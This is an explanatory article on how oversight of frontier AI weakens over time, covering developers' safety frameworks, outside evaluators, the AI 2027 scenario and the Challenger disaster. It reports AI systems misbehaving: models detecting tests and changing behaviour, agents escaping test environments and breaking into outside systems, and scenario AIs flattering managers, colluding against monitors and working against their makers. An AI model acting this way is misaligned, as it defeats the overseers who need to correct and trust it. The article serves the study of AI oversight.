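# Governance drift in advanced AI development: how institutions' oversight of AI can weaken over time

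## What governance drift is and who oversees frontier AI

Governance drift is the gradual loss of institutions' ability to see, judge and stop risky AI development, often without anyone deciding to give it up. These institutions include the companies that build advanced AI, the outside bodies that test it, governments and courts. The two forms of drift are erosion, in which people loosen, ignore or remove a check, and lag, in which a check stays the same while the AI it covers becomes more capable or is used in new ways.

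One example of erosion is the safety policy of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. The policy used to commit the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the measures that the company plans to take in any case from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be a good reason, but the policy still constrains the company less than it did before.

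Lag can affect the tests that developers run before releasing a model. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites research in which leading models recognized that they were being tested, with an accuracy of up to 80%, and adjusted their behavior. If a test was designed for models without this ability, researchers can learn less from it than they used to, even if nobody has changed it.

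Governance drift has no settled definition. In corporate compliance, it usually means that a firm's practice has moved away from its written policy, as in Anderson's *How to Detect Governance Drift Before It Becomes a Scandal*, published by a training company. *From Model Drift to Governance Drift*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, broadens the term to cover six kinds of drift, including drift in human judgment and in the meaning of key words. The corporate definition has a drawback for AI safety, because a company could eliminate the drift by rewriting its policy to match its laxer practice, even though its oversight would then be weaker than before.

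"Model drift" is a change in how an AI system behaves, typically because the data it processes in use no longer resemble the data it was trained on. Governance drift can occur without it, because oversight of a model can weaken while the model's behavior stays the same.

### Models, thresholds and safeguards

A model is a program that has learned its behavior from data. Because its developers do not write that behavior themselves, they find out what the model can do largely by testing it. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of these models now work as agents that write and run software, use websites and carry out multi-step tasks with little human attention.

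A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protection should begin. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed the idea in 2023 describes it as a company policy that training a model with a given level of ability is unsafe until particular protections are in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, sets one threshold at the point where a model gives a novice with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat.

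Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgment. OpenAI's tests measure proxies for the real danger, its staff add expert opinion and other evidence, and the company then reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment". Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This leaves room for drift, because people under pressure can leave the written threshold unchanged but demand more and more proof that a model has reached it. OpenAI says it has erred in the other direction, treating models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out.

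Safeguards are measures that keep a model's dangerous abilities from doing harm. They include filters that block requests for help with weapons and monitoring of what the model does. They also include encryption and access controls that protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. A rule that applies only at release does not cover it. Yet Anthropic considers sabotage by misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) a near-term concern mainly for models that AI companies use heavily themselves. Such models could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic has committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater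 risks of this kind than any it has already analyzed publicly. OpenAI's framework for legal compliance covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model will get around oversight.

### Three powers

Overseers need accurate and timely information about what a developer is building, what the tests found and how people use the result. They need the expertise and independence to judge whether the risk is acceptable. They also need the authority to delay, restrict or end the development or use of a model, and the ability to use that authority in practice.

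The powers to see, judge and stop each do little without the others. Directors may receive every test result but be unable to interpret them, and a government laboratory may find a serious flaw but have no say over the release. This scheme resembles the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which Rost applies to AI. In that account, someone can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that body can impose consequences. Imposing consequences differs from stopping because it may come after the harm. If the harm is irreversible, only a power to act beforehand helps.

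A single body can hold all three powers. The US Food and Drug Administration examines the evidence on an AI medical device before anyone may sell it, has advisory committees that meet in public, and can recall the device later. Its task is easier than overseeing frontier AI, since most of these devices are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess. Frontier AI has no equivalent regulator. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how to detect a loss of control over AI, describes present oversight as scattered, partly overlapping instruments with no single end-to-end system of control.

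### Oversight inside the company

No one outside an AI developer sees as much as its own safety team, whose members run the tests, have access to unreleased models and work alongside the people who train them. They are also well placed to judge how safe a model is, but they generally don't make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

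These procedures are part of the companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that describe which dangers developers test for and what they will do if they find them. For example, under OpenAI's framework, the company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold requires safeguards even during development. But the company itself decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and it can change the framework. At Anthropic, changes need the approval of the board, which consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

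A board of directors has more formal power than a safety team to call a halt, but it sees less of the work. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release over safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) account of its voluntary commitments. Anthropic ordinarily sends its risk reports to the board and the trust after the executives have approved them. It needs explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add relatively little to a danger that other developers' models create anyway.

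Directors therefore learn most of what they know from the managers whose plans they oversee. Anthropic has taken some steps to reduce this dependence. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly account of those reports.

### Oversight from outside

External evaluators are bodies outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. They can see only what the developer allows, but their access grew considerably during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning those models write out before answering, for its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools broadly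 comparable to those of its own risk assessors. The six may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Other evaluators get less access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and evaluators on the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish.

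OpenAI followed in November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the material offered to them includes source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat, where an outsider might learn what the staff are worried about. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet.

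Evaluators' judgments sometimes have an effect. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, then issued a second version of the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the published report. Evaluators cannot block a model's release. Their leverage comes from publishing their findings, and it depends on how much the developer, its customers or a government cares about a bad report.

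The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Their staff are technically skilled. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. However, it was up to OpenAI to fix the flaws. Rost points out that the British institute cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release, and that nobody is obliged to tell Parliament when a company refuses it access.

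Regulators have legal powers, but these often concern information. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to report serious incidents and gives the state no authority over deployment. The European Union's AI Act does let authorities withdraw systems that break its rules from the market. Rost judged that in early 2026 most member states did not yet have the capacity to enforce it. Rost acknowledges in the paper that the ratings of these arrangements are one person's judgment, but the gaps in legal power do not depend on the ratings.

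Courts can learn a great deal once a case begins, because they can order a company to produce documents and witnesses. They can also order it to change its conduct. But they can't act until somebody sues, which usually happens only after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, four months after OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports.

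### Where the idea comes from

Research on how safeguards decay is much older than frontier AI. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and found that competent, sincere people had come to accept a known fault because earlier flights had survived it. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Sidney Dekker, who studies safety in complex organizations, described a longer process in which an organization under steady competitive pressure moves towards the edge of safe operation in small steps, each making the next easier to justify. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies both accounts to AI companies, drawing on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Because all three cases ended in disaster, they can show how safeguards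 decay but not how often that decay leads to disaster, as the researchers acknowledge.

Vaughan and Dekker mostly help to explain erosion. The closest work on lag is by the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Kathleen Thelen, who study how institutions change without anyone formally changing them. A rule can stay the same while circumstances change, until it no longer serves its original purpose. Scholars call this policy drift, and Baines (2017), in *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies*, notes that they have widely used the term for change that happens without "big reform". The approach also draws attention to politics, since someone who benefits from an outdated rule only has to block its revision.

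The third line of thought concerns timing. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can still steer it easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to choose a direction. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology and it is hard to change. In terms of the three powers, overseers are most able to stop a technology when they are least able to judge it. Barkett and colleagues add that a young industry has no mature safety standard, so whatever its companies do becomes the standard.

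Collingridge thought people could keep some control over a technology by preferring decisions they can reverse once they know more. Frontier AI allows some of this because developers release it as a series of models, and each new model is a chance to test and, if necessary, wait. These chances are less useful if each release makes more customers, and more of the developer's own research, dependent on the next one.

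## How oversight weakens in the AI 2027 scenario

On April 3, 2025, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2027* predicts that the effects of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. In the story, an invented US company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research during 2027 and has an AI far beyond human ability by the end of the year. The scenario also describes in detail how a company and a government could lose control of a technology while repeatedly discussing its dangers.

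*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His co-authors are the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard computer science student; and the blogger Scott Alexander. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says he helped part-time with writing and publicity, and he takes no credit for the forecast. The group wrote one period at a time, asked what would happen next, and started over from scratch several times. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website, they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

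The authors call the scenario a prediction, not a recommendation, and hope it does not come true. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for its main developments, but their medians (the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%) were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030. They consider the scenario much less certain after 2026 and think the developments it places in 2027 could happen up to about five times faster or slower.

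The AI Futures Project has since moved the scenario's dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without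 AI.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports others' estimate of a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. He himself puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Outsiders can't check the most important evidence behind METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted it as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

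### The story up to the vote

OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, mainly to speed up its own research. In January 2027 its safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself to other servers and survive there. OpenBrain cites this danger as a reason not to release the model, which it also wants to use for its own research. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues' notes to the scenario, about 200 employees, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. Ten of the employees work on aligning the models with their makers' aims. Safety researchers had warned for years that using AI internally to speed up AI research could leave humans unable to keep up, and OpenBrain uses that warning to argue for telling the public less.

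OpenBrain briefs the White House, the only body it thinks could stop it. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to do so. Officials raise the idea of nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers from the tech industry argue against it, and the government settles for stricter security terms in its contract with OpenBrain. China then steals Agent-2, which heightens the sense of a race.

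By April, OpenBrain is trying to align Agent-3, but its researchers cannot look inside the model to check its goals directly. The model's good behavior in tests is equally consistent with training having worked and with the model acting differently later. Most insiders assume that training has worked. The company's general attitude is that its methods seem to work and "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers". When staff notice bad behavior, they patch it, but they can't tell whether they have fixed the cause.

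In May the Defense Department requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company uses this to sideline or dismiss some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and people sympathetic to AI safety, the last group because it fears they will become whistleblowers. AI now does so much of the work that losing them does the company little harm. Employees of AI companies have had some influence because their employers need them, and in the scenario automation reduces that influence.

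OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement counted only external release as deployment. Since Agent-3 stays inside the company, the British testers never see it, and OpenBrain has not broken its promise. The EU is also behind, because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there.

Over the summer the company starts taking Agent-3's advice on strategy, including how to divide its resources and how to handle the government. Managers are skeptical at first but relax as the model builds a good record on short-term decisions, whose results they can check. The model's tendency to flatter makes it less useful on questions where nobody can easily tell good advice from bad.

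In July, OpenBrain's American rivals realize that they cannot keep up and call for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they are too late because OpenBrain already has the president's support. OpenBrain then releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, to the public, only a week after external evaluators received it. It does so even though their preliminary results suggest that, with some further training, the model could help amateurs make biological weapons. The model does resist misuse as long as it runs on OpenBrain's own servers.

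In August the president asks whether the AIs are really on America's side, and a small group of officials draws up plans for what to do if an AI goes rogue. They agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for its data centers. But when the president asks how alignment works, OpenBrain itself answers, assuring the president that its systems are fully obedient.

Agent-4 arrives in September. It does AI research better than any human, and OpenBrain's staff oversee it about as closely as a board of directors oversees a company. Agent-3, the weaker model, does most of the supervision. It finds several anomalies that could each be harmless but together suggest that Agent-4 is working against its makers, and the alignment researchers set out the case in a memo. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build something more transparent. Company leaders are interested,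 but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. OpenBrain has also handed much of its daily operation to Agent-4, including its cybersecurity.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, which includes both government officials and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after employees protest, so the staff retain some influence.

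The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away America's lead. The chief executive poses as neutral and proposes a compromise, in which extra safety training and better monitoring would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. Previously, the safety team could see the problem but could not stop the project, while the president could stop it but relied on OpenBrain to describe the risk. The committee has both the information and the authority to act, but its voting members include the people whose project it is judging.

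### Two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, including a change to the model's written rules and a little retraining. The warning signs disappear, but the fixes have failed. The leaders are easily convinced that they have dealt with the risk, and nobody acts on the alignment team's growing pile of memos.

OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November. Agents 2, 3 and 4 stay in place as monitors, though the first two are obsolete and Agent-4 sides with Agent-5. Agent-2, the weakest of the three, does most of the monitoring because the other two cost more to run than Agent-5, and that expense is hard to justify. The committee still gives Agent-5 more autonomy, since its members decided months earlier that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. China offers large concessions in return for a pause,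 but OpenBrain persuades the president to refuse. By 2028 people mock those who predicted disaster. Trust in the AI grows with every week that passes without incident, until the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. The committee doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately, but OpenBrain restricts communication between Agent-4's copies and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who multiply the project's expertise by five and make groupthink less likely. Within weeks, the enlarged team finds enough evidence to convince the leadership to switch Agent-4 off. OpenBrain replaces it with Safer-1, a model whose reasoning humans can read, even though Safer-1 speeds up research only about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

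In this version, a few humans keep control. The president effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Some of the people in charge fantasize about taking over the world. The committee does adopt some checks on its members. The full committee must approve changes to the AI's rules, and every member can read the others' exchanges with the models.

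The public has no such access. When OpenBrain releases a superhuman model in 2028, it secretly instructs the model to improve people's feelings about AI. The vice president, who is running for president that year, deflects the question of who controls the AIs. When an opponent proposes putting the AIs under Congress's control, the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow. The committee gives both major parties equal access to AI during the campaign, partly out of principle and partly because its members fear another whistleblower.

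The committee's vote is 6–4 in both endings, so two members changing their minds would reverse the result. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, and the public would not have known about Agent-4 without the leak. But the same leak also precedes the race ending, so publicity alone was not enough to bring about a slowdown.

The endings also differ in how OpenBrain treats the warning signs. In one, it adjusts the model until they go away. In the other, it leaves them in place long enough to find the cause, outsiders examine the evidence, and the leadership accepts a less capable model. Government support makes this easier because the extra computing power protects OpenBrain's position while it rebuilds.

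The better outcome in the slowdown ending also depends on luck. By April 2028, AIs have written most of the argument that the newest model, Safer-4, is safe, along with most of the tests. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The pressures are much the same as in the race ending, but things turn out better because the new training method has produced an AI with the intended goals. AI 2027 presents the slowdown ending as what would most likely leave humans in control, but does not endorse many of the choices in it. The ending illustrates what outside experts might contribute, but it is not evidence that bringing them in works.

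The table links the main steps to the mechanisms behind them.

| Step in the scenario | Main mechanism | Form of drift |
|---|---|---|
| About 250 people know what Agent-2 can do | Outdated rules: the public learns about models when they are released, and this one is not | Lag |
| Doubters carry the burden of proof | Uneventful success | Erosion |
| OpenBrain removes safety sympathizers | Loss of internal dissent | Erosion |
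| Britain's testers see only models due for external release | Outdated rules | Lag |
| Managers defer to Agent-3's advice | Reliance on AI | Erosion |
| Rivals' call for regulation fails | Politics | Lag |
| Weaker models supervise stronger ones | Reliance on AI for review | Lag |
| Leaders keep Agent-4 running despite the memo | Competition | Erosion |
| OpenBrain's leaders sit on the Oversight Committee | Dependence on the overseen company | Neither: a new check with a built-in weakness |
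| Quick fixes remove the warning signs (race ending) | Competition | Erosion |
| Quiet months lead to more autonomy for Agent-5 (race ending) | Uneventful success | Erosion |
| A small committee controls the AI (slowdown ending) | Politics | Lag: Congress has the same powers as before, but they reach less of what matters |

### What depends on speed and misalignment

Several of the early steps could happen without very fast progress or an AI with bad aims, as long as the company has a valuable model, a rival and a plausible reason for secrecy. A narrow definition of deployment excludes internal models no matter how slowly they improve. A company can push out safety-minded employees, or ask doubters to prove their case, even when its AI is quite ordinary.

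Speed matters more from the summer onward. In September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in its methods every week. At that pace, the 30 days Anthropic allows itself to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model would leave the public more than four years of progress behind. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic in November 2026, the public would be about two months behind. Slower progress would also give OpenBrain time to train better monitors and Congress time to hold hearings and pass a law. It would also weaken the argument that a pause of a few months would hand China the lead, because a few months would make less difference.

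The catastrophe happens, and the memo is right, only if the AI is misaligned. The authors are unsure about this part. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving the particular AI goals in the scenario a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and added that any single guess about an AI's exact aims is unlikely to be right. The story also assumes that by 2027 OpenBrain's models no longer reason in text that people can read. If they still did, the authors write, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more hopeful. The internal models that METR examined in early 2026 still wrote out their reasoning.

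The scenario may be too optimistic in another respect. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no memo or leak, and perhaps no committee.

AI 2027's account of how institutions lose their ability to judge an AI can be sound even if its account of the AI's motives is wrong. If Agent-4 had been harmless all along, the committee in the race ending would have had the same inconclusive evidence and could have voted the same way, with a good result. The committee's oversight would still have been just as weak, because people would see months without visible trouble both from an aligned AI and from one waiting for a better opportunity.

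The full sequence is less likely than any one of its steps, and AI 2027 presents it as one of many possible futures. But oversight could fail even if only some of the steps occurred. For instance, a company might keep its safety-minded staff and still ignore their memo.

### Critics and later scenarios

The best-known objections to the scenario concern the technology and its timing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed it as fiction. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, argued in early 2026 that AI would need far more practical skill for events to unfold this way, and that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay complete social change. Both criticisms appear in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian article that relays a report from *The Guardian*.

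Murray's point also applies to institutions. In the race ending, most senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 within a few months, and the military soon hands it major responsibilities. Real ministries and armies usually take much longer to adopt new technology, which would give people more time to notice a problem. But inertia also slows legislators and regulators. If AI research inside a company speeds up while everything outside moves at its usual pace, overseers will fall further behind.

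The scenario's account of who oversees AI is also open to dispute. OpenBrain's external evaluators get a product shortly before its release, whereas METR has already studied the internal models of four real companies, though Mother Jones notes that such access still depends on company policy. The scenario also gives courts almost no role, but California has now sued OpenAI, four months after the breach that prompted the suit. In the scenario, about four months pass between OpenBrain's attempt to align Agent-3 and the White House's alarm in August, so a defender of the scenario could reasonably answer that courts would act, but too late.

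The AI Futures Project's later work focuses more on who holds power. In October 2025 the group published *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, about a danger that it said "didn't quite happen" in the earlier scenarios. A January 2026 piece covers what happens when several superhuman AIs compete for control.

The biggest change came in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which is a recommendation. In its story, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe a verified deal between the two countries that bans runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The deal leaves about a decade to work on alignment and spread power more widely, and it keeps the process reversible.

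Plan A addresses several weaknesses in oversight at OpenBrain. Multiple companies in multiple countries develop AI slowly, so no single company or committee holds all the power. They disclose "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it to Axios, so outsiders can check their work. Because China slows down too, the fear of losing a two-month lead is no longer the deciding factor in every dispute.

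Supporters of faster AI development rejected the idea that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group was "not exactly de-growthers" and that people need to avoid the risks if they want the benefits. A harder problem is that the plan depends on the kind of government action that does not come in time in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo accepts that the plan's audience will probably not listen but thinks it is still worth recommending what would be good. In November 2026 the group also proposed verified disclosures of how AI companies allocate their computing power as a smaller first step.

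## How a run without accidents lowers safety standards

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy partly because months have passed without visible trouble. NASA managers reasoned similarly about a known fault in the space shuttle. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts. Vaughan drew the idea of the normalization of deviance from the years of decisions that led up to the accident.

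### From anomaly to accepted risk

The fault was in the shuttle's two booster rockets. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. Its engineers expected hot gas never to touch the rings. But in 1977, before the first flight, a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load instead of closing, as the engineers had expected. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. Thiokol did not think the gap would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same.

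The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with an O-ring burned 0.053 inches deep. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system. Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight either.

When two more rings came back damaged in February 1984, Thiokol presented a calculation that hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% as a reason to keep flying. It now expected damage and allowed it up to a set size, even though the damage had shown that the joint wasn't working as designed.

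In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Soot got past the main ring in two of the joints between segments, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". On a flight that April, a main ring eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed, so only the backup ring held.

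Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then imposed a launch constraint, meant to stop flights until someone had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He waived it for each of the next six flights. The commission found that three senior officials involved in preparing *Challenger*'s launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its records, although a Thiokol task force was still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the request, told the commission he had done so because he was asked to.

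In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a sequence that recurred over these years. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officials acknowledged that the risk had grown, a review examined the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return then became evidence at the next review, so the reviews themselves lowered the standard even though people mostly followed the rules.

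On the evening of January 27, 1986, freezing temperatures were forecast overnight, and Thiokol's engineers advised against launching *Challenger* below 53°F. In a bench test at 50°F, a rubber ring that had lost contact with the metal did not regain it in ten minutes, but the engineers could not prove that the joint would fail. Thiokol's management reversed the recommendation over their objections, and *Challenger* launched the next morning with its joints at about 31°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later testified that the company had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night it had to show that it was not. Barkett and colleagues attribute this reversal of the burden of proof to pressure from a slipping launch schedule.

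The managers also misread their own data. They compared only the flights with O-ring damage, and because the damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather, temperature seemed not to matter. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cool flights being among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300.

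People still disagree about what kind of failure this was. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known about the hazard and failed to inform senior officials. Vaughan puts more weight on the managers' sincere belief that the joint was safe. If the main problem was that senior officials weren't told, better reporting would have fixed it, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have launched. But in August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers had briefed NASA headquarters on every earlier case of O-ring damage. They called the seal critical but concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued, which suggests that officials can know the facts and still accept the reasoning presented with them.

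### What 24 safe flights could show

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a shuttle was to be lost. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

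Before *Challenger*'s last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. To see how much that proves, suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster and that the flights are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the outcome of another once we know *p*. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^24. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so long a safe run would happen only 5% of the time:

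(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So the safe flights alone could not rule out a risk of about 12% per flight. Dividing 3 by the number of safe trials gives roughly the highest risk that the trials cannot rule out. By that rule, supporting the managers' figure would take about 300,000 safe flights, or more than 800 years of daily launches.

The safe flights did little to settle the dispute between managers and engineers. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on the managers', so a neutral observer should have moved only slightly towards the managers' view. One loss was far more informative, because the chance of at least one in the first 25 flights was 22% on the engineers' estimate and 0.025% on the managers'.

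NASA had better evidence of the risk than the count of safe flights. A NASA range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature rockets might fail about 1 time in 50, or less than 1 time in 100 with special care. The damaged O-rings were evidence too. NASA officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because the gas had burned only a third as deep into a ring as it took to make one fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because the engineers did not design the beam to crack at all.

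The calculation is even less reassuring for AI. After ten safe major releases, a developer could only lower the upper bound on accident risk to 26% per release, even if the eleventh model were just like the first ten. But developers build each model to be more capable than the last, often train it differently, and let it do more on its own. *Challenger* also flew outside the range of past experience, at 31°F when the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. Nor are the releases independent, since successive models share training methods and monitoring tools, and one blind spot can affect them all. Even a million harmless conversations with one model can't be counted as separate tests of how it was trained, because they all depend on the same training.

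The calculation also assumes that people notice every failure. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January. Until then, the company would have counted that test as uneventful.

A developer can still learn from past releases whether its staff and procedures can handle the kinds of harm that turn up often in ordinary use. Models released a few months apart also have a lot in common, so this evidence is relevant to the next one. Past releases are least informative about a danger that requires an ability the earlier models lacked.

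### Why near misses reassure people

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested the psychology behind this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants rated a manager who had made several questionable decisions about an unmanned spacecraft, such as skipping an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, others that it failed because of the flaw, and others that the flaw caused trouble but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and higher than after the failure.

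In another experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a severe storm was almost certain. They knew such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

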